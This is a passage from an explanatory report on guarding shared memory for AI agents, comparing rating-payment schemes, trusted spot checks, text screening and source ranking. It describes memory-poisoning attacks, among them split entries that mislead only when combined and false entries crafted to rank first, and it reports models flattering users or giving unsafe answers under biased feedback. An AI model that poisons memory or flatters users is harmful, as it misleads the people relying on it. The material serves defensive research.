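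Triggers can also arise when a memory applies a true lesson too widely. In another of Pan and colleagues' tests, all the records were genuine, but they made a habit that suited one setting look suitable everywhere. DeepSeek-V4-Flash behaved properly on 99.4 percent of tasks within the original setting and 26.7 percent of tasks outside it. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 100 and 52 percent. If one task in a hundred fell outside the setting, DeepSeek would still behave properly on 98.7 percent of all tasks, and most users would have good reason to approve.

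An attacker can also divide the harm among several entries. *MemIncept*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, describes an attack that uses a group of ordinary-looking queries to create memory entries that mislead the agent only when combined. The attack was about as successful as openly malicious ones, and the entries were hard for both automatic filters and people to flag.

Suppose such an attack needs three entries, and the agent retrieves each independently for one in five related tasks. Only 4 percent of the people who use one of these entries will also get the other two. The other 96 percent will find it as helpful as any sound entry. When the combination does cause a failure, a single "unhelpful" rating counts against all three entries and any harmless ones retrieved with them.

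The operator could save the full list of retrieved entries with each rating and look for combinations that fail. But 1,144 entries form about 650,000 pairs and 249 million groups of three, so most combinations would never get a rating. The search is more likely to work if the attacker has written the entries to appear together on one kind of task, because users with that task would see the failure repeatedly.

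### When users prefer the wrong answer

Honest ratings can also reward entries that please users without helping them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It added in May that a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. There is no reason to think those users were lying about which answers they liked.

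*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how this kind of approval affects an agent's memory. It gave nine models a mix of correct and misleading memories, then asked three rounds of related questions. After each round, the system stored the model's answer. In one version of the test, it also stored the reaction of a simulated user who praised risky shortcuts and criticised cautious answers.

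By the third round, 87.8 percent of answers were unsafe with this feedback, compared with 80.1 percent without it. The effect was larger for some models. On questions asking for advice, the feedback raised GPT-5's share of unsafe answers in the third round from 59 to 78 percent. Both overall figures are high because the researchers started with a memory full of misleading entries. They also told the simulated users to be biased, so the test measures how such feedback affects an agent, but not how often real users give it.

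Paying users to rate honestly would not correct this bias. Suppose a risky shortcut pleases 90 percent of users and careful advice pleases 40 percent. If eleven users rate each entry honestly and the majority decides, the gate will almost always keep the shortcut but will keep the careful advice only a quarter of the time.

Users might change their minds about an entry once they see its consequences, but peer prediction works best if they rate it immediately, before they can discuss it with each other. The operator could pay for the immediate rating and let users correct it later without affecting the payment.

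### Screening the text and ranking by source

Operators can also defend memory without ratings, by checking an entry's text before storing it or by giving preference to entries from trusted sources. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, August 2026) tested both defences in Aegis, an open-source memory system made by Karunanidhi's own company.

The test used LongMemEval, a set of questions about long chat histories. For each of 120 questions, a language model wrote three short conversations that stated a wrong answer. In one, the user had 15 Spotify playlists, when the correct number was 20. The 360 false entries made up 1.2 percent of the store but reduced the share of correct answers from 85 to 30 percent. The system retrieved 15 entries per question. On average, three were false, and a false one always ranked first.

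Aegis's text screening rejected none of the 360 entries. In another test, its strongest version caught 83 percent of hidden commands and wrongly flagged only 3.5 percent of harmless texts that contained suspicious words, but the false entries contained no commands. Karunanidhi argues that a filter generally can't tell a false statement from a true one without information from outside the text.

Screening can work better against attacks that leave traces in the text, but it is hard to do well. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to look for MINJA queries. Instructions written for the attack on patient records caught 131 of that attack's 135 queries, but none of the 135 aimed at the shopping agent. More general instructions caught 53 of the shopping-agent queries, but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries about patient records.

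Sunil and colleagues let a language model help decide how much to trust each new entry. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones, so the memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, all with a perfect trust score, though 54 of them were poisoned. Pan and colleagues tried five defences on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The best lowered the average success of the attacks from 58.8 to 50.6 percent, mostly by stopping one type of attack. It did nothing against the biased selection of genuine records.

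Ranking by source does not require anyone to judge the text. Aegis gives each entry a score that adds up, among other things, its similarity to the question and the trustworthiness of its source, each multiplied by a weight. The user's own conversations have a trust value of 0.7, and material from untrusted sources has a value of zero. With the default weights of 0.60 for similarity and 0.15 for trust, an untrusted entry ranks higher if its lead in similarity is more than

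0.7 × 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.175

The false entries used the wording of the questions, which gave them a lead of 0.32, so the defence made no measurable difference. Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.45 for similarity and 0.35 for trust, which raised the lead the false entries needed to 0.544. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Contents of the store | No ranking by source | Default weights | More weight on trust |
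| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False entries from untrusted sources | 30.0 | 31.7 | 47.5 |
| The same, plus many harmless but irrelevant untrusted entries | 31.7 | not tested | 70.0 |
| No false entries, but the right answers come from untrusted sources | 85.8 | not tested | 4.2 |

The new weights helped as long as the questions could be answered without untrusted entries. When the right answers came from untrusted sources, the system retrieved none of them for any of the 120 questions. Most of the useful entries in an open shared memory come from strangers, so the last row is close to the normal case for such a memory.

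Choi and colleagues' system has a similar weakness. Giving unvetted lessons a tenth of the normal weight kept every directly planted lesson from reaching the guard. But an honest lesson from an unvetted user would also need to match a request ten times as closely as a vetted one to rank equally.

Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many untrusted entries the system can retrieve at once, instead of lowering their scores, but has not tested this. The limit would have to be strict, because the false entries took up only three of the 15 places and a limit of three would have kept none of them out. Even with a limit of one, a false entry would have taken that place whenever it matched the question better than the honest untrusted entries did.

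Ratings could help decide which strangers' entries get those few places. They can supply the outside information that text screening lacks, since a user with 20 playlists knows that an answer of "15" is wrong. But people often ask an agent about things they don't know, and then they can't recognise a false answer.

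## Checking some entries against trusted judgement or outcomes

All the payment rules so far compare raters with one another. An operator can instead use a trusted reviewer or test to judge a random sample of entries. It then pays the raters of those entries for matching the result and pays a flat amount for all other ratings.

Suppose the operator checks each entry with probability p by having a trusted employee use it once, and pays R for a match. In the running example, a user whom the entry failed expects the employee to find it unhelpful with probability 0.61 and helpful with probability 0.39. Hiding the failure therefore costs the user an average of

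(0.61 − 0.39) × p × R = 0.22pR

If the operator checks 10 percent of entries and pays $20 for a match, that comes to 44 cents. A satisfied user who reports a failure loses $1.48. The flat amount doesn't affect the choice, because users get it whichever button they press.

This calculation doesn't depend on other users' ratings, so honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the others do. If everyone else presses "helpful" or rates entries by their length, a user gains nothing by doing the same. The impossibility theorem about visible features doesn't apply, because it covers only rules that compare raters with one another.

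Simple matching has the same weakness as output agreement when bad entries are rare. If 95 percent of entries are sound, a disappointed user earns more by hiding the failure, even if the operator checks every entry. Gao and colleagues avoid this by using Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule with the trusted check in place of a peer's rating, so matches on unrelated entries count against the rater. Honest raters then earn an average of 18 percent of the stake R per check when 80 percent of entries are sound, and 5.3 percent when 95 percent are. If the operator checks 10 percent of entries, R must be about $14 in the first case and $47 in the second to cover 25 cents of effort.

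### Checks against an outside stake

Suppose a user gains G if the gate keeps an entry, and a false rating raises the chance of that by Δ. Under simple matching, a disappointed user does best to be honest if

p > ΔG / 0.22R

With three ratings per entry, Δ is 0.23. If the user's stake is $20 and a match pays $100, the operator has to check 21 percent of entries.

A check works better if it establishes whether the entry is sound and overrides the ratings. Lying then benefits the user only when the operator doesn't check. A disappointed user also believes the entry has a 68 percent chance of being bad, so the expected loss from lying is 0.36pR instead of 0.22pR. Together, these effects reduce the share of entries the operator has to check to 11 percent.

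Payments still don't deter an attacker with a lot to gain. An attacker who submits six false ratings forfeits at most $600 in rewards, which is little if they expect $6,000 from a harmful entry. The operator can remove the entry after checking it, but if they check 11 percent of entries, a single planted entry goes unchecked 89 percent of the time. The operator could instead give each entry a small chance of a check every time an agent retrieves it. A 1 percent chance per use gives a 95 percent chance of a check by the 300th use.

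### Why peer prediction can increase the number of checks

Gao and colleagues prove that an operator can't manage with fewer checks by using peer prediction, instead of a flat payment, for the ratings it doesn't check. The proof assumes a condition that most known peer-prediction rules meet.

The condition concerns raters' best effortless strategy, the one that matches trusted checks most often without real evaluation. It holds if everyone using this strategy would be an equilibrium, and would pay each rater at least as much as honesty, when the operator makes no checks and honest rating takes no effort. When the condition holds, the hybrid needs at least as many checks to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium as the flat payment needs to make honesty dominant.

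In the running example, suppose half the entries are long, honest rating takes 25 cents of effort, and the operator puts $10 at stake on each rating. With flat payments, a check earns an honest rater $1.80 on average and a lazy one nothing. If the operator checks a fraction p of entries, 1.80p must exceed 0.25, which means checking about 14 percent of them.

Now suppose the operator pays for unchecked ratings under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, also with $10 at stake. Raters who all follow length earn $5 for each unchecked rating, while honest raters earn $1.80. The checks have to make up for both the effort and this difference of $3.20:

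1.80p > 0.25 + 3.20(1 − p)

The operator now has to check 69 percent of entries. It would have to check 77 percent to make honesty the better strategy for a single rater while everyone else rates by length.

The general proof considers the same two possibilities. To make honesty the best-paid equilibrium, the operator must either make the effortless equilibrium pay less than honesty or stop it from being an equilibrium. In both cases, the checks have to compensate raters for their effort and for any peer prediction payments they give up. With a flat payment, the checks only have to compensate for effort.

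Gao and colleagues show that the condition holds for every rule they knew of that doesn't need the prior and works with any group of three or more raters, including output agreement, correlated agreement and the robust truth serum. They assume all raters can see some feature that divides the entries evenly. They count only checks, not rewards, on the grounds that rewards such as grades or points cost the operator nothing.

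*Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) disputes the conclusion that peer prediction makes things worse. It rates each payment rule by the share of tasks an operator would have to check to motivate the same effort at the same cost. It cites simulations in which peer prediction rivalled checking 20 percent of tasks if raters were already making a fairly high effort. However, its model assumes that raters honestly report what they observe, so it doesn't cover the case where everyone starts rating by length. Peer prediction may therefore reduce the checks needed in a store where most raters are already honest, but the operator can't rely on it to keep them honest.

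### Evidence from classrooms

The flat-payment rule comes from a university course. *Mechanical TA* (Wright, Thornton and Leyton-Brown, 2015) describes three years of peer grading in a class of about 70 students who wrote weekly essays. Teaching assistants marked all of a student's reviews until they were good enough. The student then became an "independent" reviewer and got full marks for each later review unless an assistant checked it. Assistants checked a random sample of essays. They also checked every essay with a grade of 80 percent or more, because giving everyone a high grade was the easiest way to avoid work.

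In the third year, students could also practise on old essays with known grades, and every student had become an independent reviewer by the end of the course. Independent reviewers wrote clearly better reviews than supervised ones, but the system had promoted them because their reviews were good. The course had no comparison group under a different reward rule, so it provides little evidence of how much the checks improved honesty.

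The checks also took a lot of work. In four later classes of 118 to 194 students, assistants checked between 474 and 934 essays per class (Zarkoob and Leyton-Brown, 2024, *Mechanical TA 2*). That was at least a fifth of all the essays, even though the assistants concentrated on suspiciously high grades and essays whose graders disagreed.

de Alfaro, Shavlovsky and Polychronopoulos (2015), in *Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading*, tried a hybrid in CrowdGrader, a tool that originally scored students on how closely they agreed with their classmates. In one class of 83, the share of students who gave full marks to everything rose to 60 percent, and careful graders got low scores for disagreeing. The researchers then let instructors grade some of the work. CrowdGrader compared students with the instructor where possible and with classmates otherwise.

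In larger classes, 24.3 percent of students gave only full marks before the change, compared with 11.3 percent in assignments where instructors used the new option. Many of the remaining top marks were deserved, since the instructor's grade was within 10 percent of the maximum in 73 percent of cases. Instructors chose whether to use the option, so other differences between the classes may explain part of the drop.

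An example from de Alfaro and colleagues also supports Gao and colleagues' theorem. In it, 100 students each grade five submissions and spend five minutes on each. To discourage errors of more than one point out of ten, the instructor has to grade 13 submissions, which gives each student a 50 percent chance of being compared with the instructor. If a flat reward replaces the comparison with classmates, the same formula gives a required chance of only 25 percent, or six submissions. The hybrid needs more because an honest student in a careless class loses marks for disagreeing with classmates.

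### A hierarchy of raters

A hybrid is most useful when there are very many raters. In de Alfaro and colleagues' other design, the number of trusted checks doesn't grow with the number of raters. The raters form a tree with the operator at the top. Each rater shares one entry with the person above, and the system scores the rater by comparing the two people's ratings of it. Raters don't know which entry is shared.

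Raters directly below the operator do best to be honest, because their ratings are compared with the operator's honest judgement. The raters below them are then compared with honest ratings, so they also do best to be honest, and so on down the tree. De Alfaro and colleagues prove that honesty is the only equilibrium.

Suppose each person supervises ten others and each rater judges ten entries. Ten trusted checks then support 1,110 raters on three levels, who can cover 10,000 entries. Each rating has a 10 percent chance of being checked by comparison, so raters have the same incentive as if the operator checked 1,000 of those entries itself.

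The argument depends on everyone higher up responding to the payments. If one rater in ten is lazy or hostile, there is only an 81 percent chance that both people above a third-level rater are honest. A hostile rater near the top could reward a hundred others for false ratings. An operator should fill the upper levels with people it can identify, such as its own staff.

### Checking one answer more often than the other

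An operator can also check fewer ratings by making the chance of a check depend on the rating. Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2020), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, study raters who earn R for matching a check and nothing otherwise. In the running example, if R is $20 and honest rating takes 25 cents of effort, an operator that checks all ratings with equal probability has to check 23 percent of them.

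With separate rates, x for "helpful" and y for "unhelpful", honesty has to pay more than always pressing either button. This requires

0.1525y − 0.0975x ≥ 0.25/20 and 0.6525x − 0.0975y ≥ 0.25/20

The lowest checking rates that satisfy both are 3.5 percent for "helpful" and 10 percent for "unhelpful". A lazy rater would normally press "helpful", so the operator checks those ratings less often, which makes pressing that button less likely to earn anything. When 95 percent of entries are sound, no single checking rate works for both buttons, but checking 6 percent of "helpful" ratings and 40 percent of "unhelpful" ones does.

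Zarkoob and colleagues prove that rates of this kind minimise the number of checks. The operator must sometimes ignore the result of a check it has already made. If one rater's "unhelpful" rating triggers a check, using the result to pay everyone who pressed "helpful" would make pressing "helpful" more attractive again.

If poisoning is a concern, these rates concentrate the checks on the wrong ratings, because an attacker who wants to keep an entry presses "helpful". The operator can reverse the rates by paying in full unless a check contradicts the rater, as in the essay course. A check is then a risk to the rater instead of a chance to earn, and the same calculation gives check rates of 10 percent for "helpful" and 3.5 percent for "unhelpful". Paying nearly every rater $20 would be expensive, so this version is better suited to points or privileges.

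### When most raters are hostile

Checking some entries against trusted judgement can make ratings useful even when most raters are hostile. In Steinhardt and colleagues' method, described earlier, the operator uses their own judgements to decide which group of like-minded raters to trust. If 30 percent of raters are reliable, at most three separate groups can be that large, so the operator has few groups to test.

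Let α be the share of reliable raters, β the share of entries the operator wants to select, and ε the allowed error. With 99 percent probability, the method succeeds if the operator checks about

log(1/(αβε)) / (βε²)

entries, multiplied by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The size of the store isn't in the formula, so a store of ten million entries needs no more checks than one of ten thousand.

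The share of bad entries that gets through also depends on how well reliable raters can distinguish sound entries from bad ones. In the running example, they approve 90 percent of sound entries and 15 percent of bad ones, and the theorem allows up to

(1 + 1/0.75) × ε = 2.33ε

of the selected entries to be bad. To guarantee at most 5 percent, ε has to be about 0.021. If 30 percent of raters are reliable and the operator selects 80 percent of the entries, the formula gives about 14,000 checks, before the constant. SAP's store has 1,144 entries, so checking all of them would be easier.

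The theorem is also hard to apply to larger stores, because it requires each rater to judge about 1/(βα³ε⁴) entries, which is more than 200 million here. Steinhardt and colleagues think that raters could probably judge fewer but that the operator's share of the work is already close to the minimum.

### Influence earned from past accuracy

An operator can also use later outcomes to decide how much influence each rater gets, without paying anyone. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe an algorithm called the influence limiter. The system predicts whether a user will like an item and updates the prediction after each rating by someone else. Once the user has tried and rated the item, the system calculates how much each earlier rating improved or worsened the prediction. It caps the damage a rater's next rating can do at the net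 improvement from their past ratings, plus a small starting allowance.

To limit the total damage from n fake accounts to c, the operator gives each new account an allowance of c/n. Suppose the operator measures damage as squared error and sets c to 1 and n to 1,000, so each new account can add at most 0.001 to the error. The system gives an entry a 75 percent chance of helping, and a new rater's "unhelpful" would normally lower this to 39 percent. If the entry then helped, the squared error would be 0.37 instead of 0.06, so the limiter lowers the prediction only to 74.8 percent. If the entry fails, this small change reduces the squared error by 0.003, and the rater's allowance rises to 0.004.

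The limit holds no matter how few raters are honest. But a total damage of 1 can turn one completely correct prediction into a completely wrong one, so 1,000 fake accounts could get a harmful entry accepted. Setting c to 0.1 would prevent that, but honest newcomers would start with a tenth of the influence. No useful system can withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts, because the more it can withstand, the more information it must discard from honest raters.

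An attacker can also earn influence with accurate ratings and then use it all on one entry. The attacker will still have done at least as much good as harm by the algorithm's measure, apart from the small allowance. But that measure is squared error, which counts a leak of private data like any other bad result, so the leak can do more harm than the algorithm records. Resnick and Sami also count only a rating's immediate effect on the prediction, not whether it misleads the system later.

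In a recommender system, each user's own later rating can serve as the outcome because the predictions are for that user. But in a shared memory, attackers could use other accounts to confirm their own ratings, so the operator would have to rely on outcomes that users can't invent.

### What can serve as a trusted check

Coding agents offer the best opportunities for these checks, because the operator can run a stored command or procedure and see whether the tests pass. The operator should run the tests on its own machines, since an attacker could report false results or supply tests that always pass. Where such tests are easy to run, the operator can use them directly to decide which entries to keep. Xiong and colleagues' history-based deletion worked this way when strict evaluation supplied the scores. User ratings then matter mainly for problems that the tests don't cover.

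Task success is weaker evidence, because an agent can succeed despite a bad entry or fail despite a good one. The operator can measure an entry's contribution by running similar tasks with and without it. If the entry raises the success rate from 60 to 70 percent, the operator needs about 350 runs of each kind to detect the difference reliably. This is practical only for entries that agents retrieve often.

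Human reviewers can judge facts, advice and safety problems that automatic tests miss. But, as Wilson points out in the proposal for cq, they can't always reproduce the conditions in which an agent used an entry. The operator can also reuse old judgements, as the essay course did with its practice essays. The operator could regularly give a rating agent some entries of known quality, in an isolated test environment where bad ones can do no harm.

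A trusted check can be noisy, but it must not share the raters' shortcuts. If a language model does the checking and prefers long, well-formatted entries, paying raters to match it teaches them to prefer such entries too. AgentDriver performed worse with Xiong and colleagues' automatic judge than with a fixed memory, so an operator should test any automatic judge against known outcomes before paying people to agree with it.

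Some entries have no good check. A reviewer can't verify a user's personal preference without asking that user, and the results of career or investment advice may take years to appear. Entries that do harm only in rare situations will usually pass a check unless the reviewer happens to test one of those situations. For high-risk actions such as sending data or making payments, the operator could require approval each time, whatever the entry's rating.
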